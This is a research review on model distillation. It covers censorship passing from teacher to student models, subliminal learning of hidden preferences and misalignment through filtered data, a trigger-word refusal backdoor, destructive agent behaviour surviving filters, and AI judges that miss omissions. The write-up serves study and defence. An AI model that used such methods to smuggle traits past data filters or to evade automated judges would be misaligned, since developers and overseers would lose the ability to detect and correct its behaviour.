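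The uniform refusals are clearer evidence than the stock answers of whether a student withholds what its teacher withholds. The stock answers taught the student a political position as well as an omission, so they can't show how well an omission passes by itself. The refusals contained no position on Taiwan, and they passed to the student more easily.

### Why R1's students mostly kept answering

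Both of Naseh and colleagues' results make sense if whether a student censors depends on how often its teacher's censorship appears in the training data. In their own experiment, they made sure it appeared. According to Rager and colleagues, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 largely on logic, reasoning and coding. If the 800,000 examples for the students had a similar mix, few would have led R1 to censor anything. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that a few censored answers got in anyway, which would fit the scattered refusals about Tiananmen.

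Timing may also have mattered. DeepSeek sampled answers for fine-tuning R1 before a final round of reinforcement learning, which Cyberey and Evans describe as partly aimed at safety. If the students' training examples were also sampled before that round, the model that wrote them may have censored less than the finished R1.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) suggests that refusals are rare in ordinary work. Eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts to answer finance questions about company reports, and only 18 (0.08%) ended in a refusal. Most of the refusals followed a mention of Chinese political leaders. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. At this rate, a set of 1,000 financial answers would contain about one refusal, compared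 with the ten or more that Naseh and colleagues added. It isn't clear whether a student responds to the number of refusals or to their share of the data, so one can't simply scale these figures up to a set of 800,000.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, ran a more controlled test. They trained small Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any prompt that contained a trigger. The most effective trigger was a few common words inserted at random. When the trigger was present, these teachers refused 99% to 100% of the time. The teachers then answered prompts from Dolly, a general instruction set, and students learned from either the written answers or the token probabilities behind them. None of the students' training examples showed a triggered refusal.

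The students that learned from the text refused 1.1% of triggered prompts on average, barely up from 0.75% before training. The sampling explanation predicts this, because the text had no examples of how to respond to the trigger. But the students that learned from probabilities refused 57.5% on average, and one reached 85.5%. Even when a teacher answers normally, it probably makes the first word of a refusal slightly more likely if some of the trigger words are present. A student can learn this from probabilities but not from written text.

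So leaving refusals out of the training data seems to protect a student only if it learns from text. A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one can train on the large model's full probabilities, and might pass on a refusal that appears nowhere in the data. However, each student came from the same model family as its teacher, and the trigger was artificial, so a refusal tied to a real subject might behave differently.

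### How often would a developer collect such answers?

Outside finance, the risk depends heavily on what the developer asks the teacher. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. According to CEIAS's summary, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their responses were shorter and more often inaccurate. The difference shrank on less sensitive questions.

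Leaving China out of the prompts may not avoid the problem, because Chinese models can bring official Chinese positions into answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, on subjects from cuisine to the treatment of minorities. On politically sensitive subjects, about a third of answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a quarter from DeepSeek V3.2 included official Chinese statements. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most problematic subjects, such material displaced the country in question in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, the share was about 14% in both languages.

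Claude scored the answers behind these figures. They came through an online service, and the hosting companies may have added instructions, so some of the censorship may come from those instructions rather than the models. A developer collecting training data through the same service would still receive the same answers.

Not every model behaves this way. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. For ten of them, willingness to help was less than 10 percentage points lower with these claims than with harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with the critical claims. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that overall comparisons between Chinese and American models depend heavily on which models are included. But when political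 requests differed only in the country named, the Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse if the country was China. Liu and colleagues point out that every copy and fine-tuned version of a model carries the restrictions in its weights. Distillation can be done without copying the teacher's weights, in which case a restriction has to pass through the teacher's outputs.

Developers often remove refusals from training data by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This would have missed R1's stock answers, which made up nearly all of the censorship that Naseh and colleagues observed. Searching for answers that lack reasoning would have caught them, but that doesn't work with a teacher whose outputs never include its reasoning.

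Silent omissions are even harder to remove. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 156,486 responses from 14 models asked to describe political figures, in up to six languages. Only 3.3% were refusals. The researchers also looked for facts that most models mentioned and one left out, such as an accusation of war crimes. They found censorship by refusal and by omission, but a given model usually relied on one or the other. A developer who removed every refusal could still be training a student on biographies that all omit the same accusation, though a student that had already learned of the accusation might still mention it.

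### When teacher and student know different things

When a teacher honestly says "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered, the student can learn to say "I don't know" too, without learning what the teacher knows. If the teacher instead supplies a fact the student has never learned, the student may memorise it, but may also learn that it is expected to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer.

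John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a version of this argument about both human annotators and models that write training data, according to The Decoder. The argument implies that a student can learn to withhold or to guess from a teacher that does neither.

The guessing half has better support. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) asked two Llama models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, a large set of trivia questions. They labelled each question with the model's answer if it was correct and with "I don't know" if it was wrong. They then trained the smaller model on either its own labels or the larger model's. It gave 125% more wrong answers on unseen questions when trained on the larger model's labels than on its own, averaged over five lengths of training.

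Part of this increase came from attempting more questions. Across the five runs, the student trained on the larger model's labels gave a total of 3,937 more wrong answers and 3,935 more right ones than the student trained on its own labels. But the encouragement to answer also made it less reliable. It was wrong on 16% of the questions it attempted, compared with 9% for the other student.

The test questions weren't in the training data, so the small model must already have learned many of the facts behind its additional right answers, although some were probably lucky guesses. The version trained on its own labels had been outputting "I don't know" for questions it could answer. This supports the withholding half of the argument only indirectly, because Wee and Baghdadi did not run the direct test of training the larger model on the smaller one's labels.

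Work on teaching models to admit ignorance suggests the same. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes models that became too ready to refuse after training on "I don't know" labels, for two reasons. Sometimes two questions that look similar to the model have different labels, and the model applies the refusal meant for one to the other. In other cases, the model learns the answer during fine-tuning, but the label is still "I don't know". A teacher that knows less than its student would supply many "I don't know" labels for questions the student can already answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also notes that such training can make models too cautious or too inclined to make up answers, and tries to avoid both by basing the labels on the model's own internal beliefs.

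When a teacher has a deliberate gap in its knowledge, what the student learns depends largely on how the teacher answers questions about the missing subject. If a developer has filtered out virology and taught the teacher to admit its ignorance, a student that learned virology in pretraining could learn to withhold it. If the teacher instead writes a fluent but wrong answer, like the filtered medical model that took bone cysts for bacteria, the student may learn the error or the confidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that overconfidence can pass in this way, with students picking up a teacher's failure to recognise uncertainty and inventing facts as a result.

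A developer can reduce the mismatch by checking the training answers against what the student knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 training answers into individual claims and quizzed the untrained student, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, on each one. They then had another model rewrite the answers without the claims the student couldn't recall consistently. The rewritten answers kept about 79% of the factual claims.

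| Test after training | Training answers | Refusals, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56% |
| Wider range of subjects | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 77% |
| Wider range of subjects | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84% |

The student made up fewer claims, but on the biographies it also refused about half the requests and stated only about half as many supported facts. On both tests, most refusals concerned subjects about which the ordinarily trained model had made up claims, so the student was usually right to refuse. On the test with the wider range of subjects, however, it also refused some requests about well-known ones. Becker and colleagues also tried training the model on its own answers, assuming it would write only what it knew. This did not reduce the made-up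 claims, because those answers already contained some.

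## Can training text carry a preference it never mentions?

Training text can carry a preference it never mentions. A student trained only on number sequences its teacher wrote can pick up the teacher's preference for a particular animal, although this usually works well only when both started as the same model. Removing refusals and slanted answers from a teacher's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the student won't pick up the teacher's habits. Nobody seems to have tested whether a tendency to omit a subject can pass this way, but experiments on related behaviours give some idea of what to expect.

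### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) introduced the name "subliminal learning" in *Subliminal Learning*, which Nature published in 2026. To create a teacher, they told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, using a system prompt (text placed before the user's first message). They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that broke a strict format, leaving only numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, without the owl prompt, and asked this student about its favourite animal in many wordings.

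Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time. A control student, trained the same way on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named it 12% of the time.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems. Besides harmless tastes, students picked up misalignment, meaning a tendency to give harmful answers, from misaligned teachers. This happened with number sequences, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and with maths reasoning, although they had kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment.

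The researchers checked whether references to the trait had slipped through the filter. They read many examples and asked language models to find the trait, but neither method detected it reliably. Stronger evidence against such references is that the same data had little effect on other models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano transferred a preference to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Preferences also failed to transfer between most of the GPT models they tried. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. If the numbers had contained an ordinary hint about owls, Qwen should have been able to learn from it too.

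### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the difference between models. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one small step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce an error, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some text. This moves the student's weights by Δ_S. The theorem says that the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. If the error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the argument comes down to one line:

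Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the size of the student's step, and J is how much each output on the text changes when each weight changes. J Δ_T is therefore how much the teacher's training changed its outputs on that text. If the training changed them at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. If the two models started from different weights, they would have different versions of J, and a step that brought their outputs closer could move the student's weights in an unrelated direction.

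The guarantee covers a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that as the change in the teacher grows, the student at first gets a clearer signal but may later recover a smaller share of the change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the effect over many training steps by repeating an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones that stood for nothing. The teacher learned the digits through the first ten. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned to copy only the three spare outputs, and only on images of random noise. It could then recognise 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

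The pull towards digit recognition was weak. The cosine similarity between the student's step and one that would have improved its digit recognition averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But it was positive on 78% of steps, and these small contributions added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the digit-improving component from each step, the student still learned to copy the spare outputs, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

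### How well the effect replicates

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service behind the original owl result, so later researchers have used models with public weights. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment with three of them. It worked in Qwen, less strongly in Gemma, and hardly at all in Ministral. They don't know why Ministral is less susceptible.

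They also replaced the animals with actors and politicians, and politicians gave the strongest results. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on a neutral teacher's numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. Teachers that continued chess openings instead of number lists also passed on preferences, though usually less strongly.

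Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Animal training also cut Qwen's share of proper one-animal answers from about 99% to 50%. Most of the other answers were off-format, and some of those stated a preference. A single percentage for "transfer" can hide much of this.

Preferences pass much more readily when teacher and student share starting weights, but they can pass without them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students using small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail. In the Pythia family, when teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the target animal than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights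 and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different architecture. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions under which a student must move towards its teacher but doesn't rule out the same movement in other cases. But many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after such long training that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

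### What carries the preference

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions.

| Account | How the preference gets into the student | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled tokens | Making "owl" more likely inside the model also makes certain numbers more likely, and the reverse | Removing those numbers stops the transfer |
| Divergence tokens | The signal sits at the rare points where teachers with different favourites would write different tokens | Skipping those points in training stops most of the transfer |
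| Steering vector | The student learns a constant shift in its internal activations that matches the teacher's | A preference passes if such a shift can produce it, and only between models that represent it alike |
| Low-rank artefact | Restricted fine-tuning can't match the teacher's numbers without also picking up the preference | Training all the weights, or changing the system prompt afterwards, removes the effect |
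| Non-semantic patterns | The teacher scrambles its preference into patterns that only a model with the same weights can decode | Shuffling or rewording the data destroys the signal |

The steering-vector account has the most detailed support. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes while reading, to shift its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by a prompt such as "You love cats". Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a closely matching direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers used as training data, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

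The account also predicted which preferences would pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the more easily a vector could make the original model favour an animal, the more the student tended to favour it after training. Preferences for four animals that the vectors couldn't promote at all didn't pass. Blank and colleagues also address the older explanations, noting that transfer continues without the entangled numbers and that divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how the student learns from it.

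Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Its rank sets how complex the addition can be. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. A developer who tested without the training prompt could easily miss an inherited preference.

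Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues did see transfer without LoRA in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so the effect can't be purely a product of LoRA. In larger models, the effect may still be much weaker without LoRA.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers the last account, which treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers. This would explain why earlier researchers lost the effect when they shuffled the numbers. Tang and colleagues got a different result. They counted how often a biased teacher began its continuations with each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So in at least some small models, a large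 part of the signal is which numbers the teacher uses more often.

These accounts may be compatible. For example, a student could learn a steering vector from a few telling tokens, and learn it more easily when trained with LoRA.

### When the text has a meaning

Number lists make a clean test, but they are unusual training data. Ordinary prose gives a teacher more ways to express a preference, and some of them carry the same meaning across models. Draganov and others showed this in a 2025 blog post, *subliminal learning across models*. A Gemma model answered open-ended questions with a hidden preference for a broad concept, such as New York City or Catholicism. Keyword filters removed references to the concept, and then a language model told what to look for discarded anything that still seemed favourable to it. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families still picked up the preference.

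The filtered text still contained faint associations. For example, the answers written to favour New York repeatedly recommended public transport as a remedy for climate change. Some readers of the post therefore preferred to call the effect "subtle generalisation" and keep the term "subliminal" for signals that only a related model can use. The distinction matters because an unrelated model might spot an association, but perhaps could not detect such signals at all. One reader explained the experiment to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it to guess the concept behind each of the five datasets, and it got three right.

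Students sometimes learned a related preference instead. Training meant to promote Stalin often produced a preference for Lenin, and after the strictest filtering, training meant to promote Catholicism produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 30 traits. Related traits passed to students in consistent clusters, though the strength of any single trait varied a lot. An auditor who tested only for the teacher's exact preference might therefore find nothing.

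The later *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer regardless of which model wrote the data or which model learned from it. The transfer survived all 11 of the tested defences that inspect or alter the data, including one in which another model reworded every example.

Filtering has also failed with training data for agents, models that act through software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher a tendency to choose destructive actions, then had it carry out harmless tasks. They discarded every record that mentioned such an action. Students trained on the rest chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks (9% to 60% across training runs), compared with 1.2% for the original model. The filter had removed a large part of the biased teacher's records and almost none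 of the control records. Dang and colleagues warn that a filter can leave a pattern across a dataset that checking examples one at a time would not reveal.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained a Llama model on agent records that Gemini had written, some of which contained harmful actions. Training raised the rate at which the model leaked confidential information in a separate test scenario from 4.6% to 24.9%. Removing the harmful actions from the records before training made almost no difference (24.6%). Records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%, so more than half of the increase appeared without any harmful intent in Gemini's instructions. Some of the increase may come simply from training on this kind of agent data, since a public tool-use dataset raised the rate to 7.3%.

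### Preventing the transfer

Since filtering the text is unreliable, researchers have tried changing the training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on the student for drifting from its original token probabilities, much as reinforcement learning keeps a policy near its reference model. The penalty was strongest during the first pass through the data, then fell gradually to zero. The test covered five models that learned maths from the reasoning of teachers with a preference for animals.

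The student's probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.9 points with the penalty. The average improvement in maths was nearly the same, at 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, although the penalty reduced Llama's gain by 7.3 points. Penalties applied late in training worked less well, and rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

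Developers can apply the penalty without knowing what the hidden preference is, but in some settings it may only delay the transfer. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the student's learning sped up again as the penalty faded, and it still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without the penalty.

A different approach is to mention the trait during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding a system prompt about owls to the training examples stopped GPT-4.1 from acquiring a general preference for owls. The student may have learned to connect the owl-related pattern with the prompt, and dropped it when the prompt was removed. This method requires the developer to know or guess the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tries to avoid that requirement by discovering the transfer without being told what to look for.

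The simplest precaution is to use a teacher and a student from different model families. Judging by the experiments with number lists, this should remove most of the effect when the data has little meaning of its own, but the results with ordinary prose are much less reassuring.

### Could an omission travel in unrelated text?

Most of this work concerns favourite things, which are a poor model of a knowledge gap. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, came closer by testing skills. They taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary function it couldn't have seen in pretraining. They then trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the first one's answers to unrelated requests, with all digits and task words removed. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs and the student's explained 38%,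 compared with 27% for a simple linear formula.

This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities. A student trained on the written text learned to reply with four numbers, as the task required, but the numbers were useless. Training on text did strengthen a skill the student already had in a weak form, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. A student from another model family gained nothing.

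Something like knowledge can therefore pass through unrelated data, so subliminal learning might partly fill a knowledge gap as well as create one. A teacher pretrained on unfiltered data is unlikely to restore much to a student pretrained on filtered data, because their weights would be very different. The risk seems greater if a developer takes a filtered model, teaches one copy the missing subject, and then uses it to train another copy of the original.

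The theorem gives some guidance on omissions because it applies to any small change in the teacher's weights, including one that makes the teacher say less. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid virology, then has it write maths lessons for another copy of the original. The student's first training step on those lessons can't move it away from the altered teacher and will probably move it slightly closer. The theorem doesn't establish whether the student would ever become noticeably quieter about virology. If it did, it would probably be leaving out facts it still retained, since a little fine-tuning on maths would hardly erase them.

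Subliminal learning is mainly a concern for gaps that a developer creates after pretraining, by unlearning or refusal training. It is less of a concern for gaps created by filtering the pretraining data, because a student that starts from the same filtered model already has the gap, and one that starts from an unfiltered model doesn't share the teacher's weights.

A model that avoids one subject behaves normally until the subject comes up, so its student would have to learn a condition as well as a behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues showed that students can learn both. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and never on other prompts. The transmission ratio (the size of the trait in the student divided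 by its size in the teacher) was therefore about 0.25. These students learned from token probabilities. A student that learned from the numbers alone needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate peaked at 17%.

Mansurov and colleagues' trigger-word experiment comes closest to testing withholding. In it, refusals often passed through token probabilities but hardly ever through text. Under the steering-vector account, a general readiness to refuse could plausibly pass, because other researchers have found a single direction in models' activations that represents refusal. It is less clear that a constant shift in activations could carry a refusal limited to one subject.

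A teacher model's dislike of something doesn't necessarily pass to its student as dislike. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of teachers that loved a thing with students of teachers that hated it. All the students had trained only on number sequences.

| Trait | Student of a teacher that loves it | Student of a teacher that hates it |
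|---|---|---|
| Cat, named as a loved animal | 42% | 39% |
| Owl, named as the favourite | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson, named as the favourite | 65% | 3% |

The original model named a cat 8% of the time, so students of the cat-hating teacher had become much fonder of cats. With owls and crimson, the students rarely named what their teacher hated, but internally they still gave it a higher probability than the original model did. For some subjects, the topic seems to pass to the student more easily than the teacher's attitude toward it. If avoidance works the same way, a teacher whose system prompt tells it never to mention a subject could make its student mention it more often. A teacher that avoids the subject because of unlearning might behave differently, since nothing in its prompt would draw attention to the subject.

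Subliminal learning can also make a model answer questions it would otherwise decline. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen declined 20% to 25% of questions about its favourite politician, both originally and after training on neutral numbers. It declined less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured a politician.

Researchers have tested preferences, harmful dispositions, a few skills, and refusals or other behaviours tied to a trigger. No published experiment seems to have trained a student on unrelated text from a teacher that silently omits a real subject, or has unlearned it, and then measured what the student says about that subject. An omission passed to the student would be harder to detect than a new preference for owls. Control students in the original experiment named the target only 12% of the time, which left far more room for a rise than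 for a fall, and models mention many facts much less often than that unless someone asks for them.

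## Can an AI judge notice what an answer leaves out?

AI judges often overlook what an answer leaves out, even when the missing fact is in their prompt. In the most detailed test so far, they were good at spotting wrong or invented statements in medical notes but did little better than chance with omissions. Making the judge check one fact at a time helps, but the best method caught only a little over a third of the notes with something missing.

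A judge can miss an omission because it doesn't know the fact or because it doesn't notice that the fact is absent. In the wasp sting example, a judge that never learned that throat swelling is an emergency can't tell that answer A should have mentioned it. A judge that did learn this, or has a first-aid guide in its prompt, may still find nothing wrong with A because everything in it is true. A deliberate knowledge gap causes the first problem, but overlooking an absence is a weakness of judges in general, and it limits how much a developer can gain by giving a judge the facts it lacks.

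### Medical notes with one fact removed

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI judge can find errors in such notes by comparing them with a transcript. The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, and they designed the checking pipeline they recommend. They have released the benchmark, prompts and judgements.

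The researchers needed test notes with known omissions. They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as the standard, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in some important way. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, corrected the clinician's note to match, and made copies that each contained a single error. Of the 500 copies, 298 lacked a fact and 202 contained an added or altered statement.

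The main measure is paired discrimination. The judge assesses the flawed note and the correct one separately, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, which differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. Here are four of them:

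| What the judge assessed | Form of answer | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the transcript supports the note | Yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Across all eight designs, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The result in the first row isn't surprising, because that prompt never asked about omissions, but asking about them raised the score only slightly.

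In ordinary use, a judge sees a single note, with no correct copy to compare it with, and must decide whether to flag it. Two of the designs with a question about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct notes. The designs that used scores rarely flagged anything.

These judges all used one model from OpenAI's GPT family, which was not allowed to reason before answering. When the researchers repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, it scored about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of the Gemini designs could also flag about a fifth of the flawed single notes with few false alarms. The weakness therefore occurs in more than one model, but its severity varies.

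People may not share AI judges' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether these were omissions or wrong statements. The physicians' task was different, so the comparison with AI judges is loose.

Omissions also cause harm outside note-taking. In *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average harm score of 0.79 for what its answers left out and 0.16 for what they said. An Opus model also scored the answers, so the omission score may be too low if that judge overlooks omissions too.

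### Why omissions are hard to find

Fox and colleagues tried several ways of improving the judge without changing its basic task. Composo's production judge was instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered paired discrimination on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling the judge to report omissions raised it only to 0.556. Asking eight times instead of once added at most about 0.05. They also used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading about the mistakes the prompt led to. GEPA's rewrite of the best judge's prompt improved the score by 0.004 on notes the optimiser hadn't seen, far less than the variation between runs.

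Most of these changes made the judge either more or less likely to criticize good and bad notes alike, and none made it much better at telling them apart. The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to object to. The judge can look up an invented allergy in the transcript, but it has no phrase to look up when the note leaves out a real one.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, had found the same weakness outside medicine. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then showed 14 models the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines, a task that a simple computer program could have solved. They scored the answers by F1, which rises when a model names missing lines and falls when it names lines that were still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71.2%, followed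 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. On code changes, no model scored above 40%.

When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code, far higher than on omissions. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or a program. The clinical notes allow a better comparison, since their wrong statements were mistakes a scribe could plausibly make.

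Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of its input as it processes each token. A deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they replaced each deleted line with a placeholder reading "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The improvement fits their explanation, but a placeholder also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Judges can't rely on placeholders in practice, because someone would have to find the omission before marking it.

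The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has these 2025 models at the top, so it is of little use for judging current ones. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) gives newer scores for a similar task with images. It tested nine models on whether an essential part was visible in pictures edited to remove it. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 46.9% of the time and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 70.1%, compared with 97.6% for people. On the unedited pictures, every model was right at least 94% of the time. Images may pose different problems from text, but newer models evidently still tend to report parts that would normally be there, even when they are missing.

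### Checking one fact at a time

A developer can give the judge a list of things to look for. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining one. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The judge therefore answers some 38 specific questions, such as "does the note record the penicillin allergy?", instead of the general question "is anything missing?"

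The other successful method does the same work in a single prompt. In an early run, GEPA had written a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt performed poorly at first because the limit on the judge's output was too tight for it to do this. When Fox and colleagues let the judge reason before answering, the same prompt caught more omissions than any other method with an acceptable false-alarm rate. Prompt optimisation had therefore failed partly because of the output limit.

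| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline, fact by fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note, but it names the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score.

A list of facts helped the judge notice omissions, but checking each fact separately helped more. In a smaller set of notes held back for testing, the plain judge's paired discrimination on omissions was 0.570. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. Letting the plain judge reason at length raised its score to 0.670, but it also got better at finding wrong statements, which remained much easier for it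 to find than omissions.

The way the pipeline combined the verdicts also affected how many omissions it caught. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed ones 92.9%. These averages differ little because one missing fact hardly changes an average over 38 facts. On the held-back notes, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. A developer who averages a checklist into a single reward could lose most of the signal about omissions in the same way.

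The pipeline uses much the same method that the researchers used to build the benchmark, so the benchmark may have favoured it. The researchers answer that a simpler fact-checking recipe with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. A physician on the team also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. But nobody outside the team has checked the judges' verdicts on omissions.

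The methods also need recalibrating for real use. Among 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 22% of those in which an earlier review had found no error, and the single prompt flagged 44%. Both methods almost always missed a fact that had been removed from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note, though some readers wouldn't count that as an omission.

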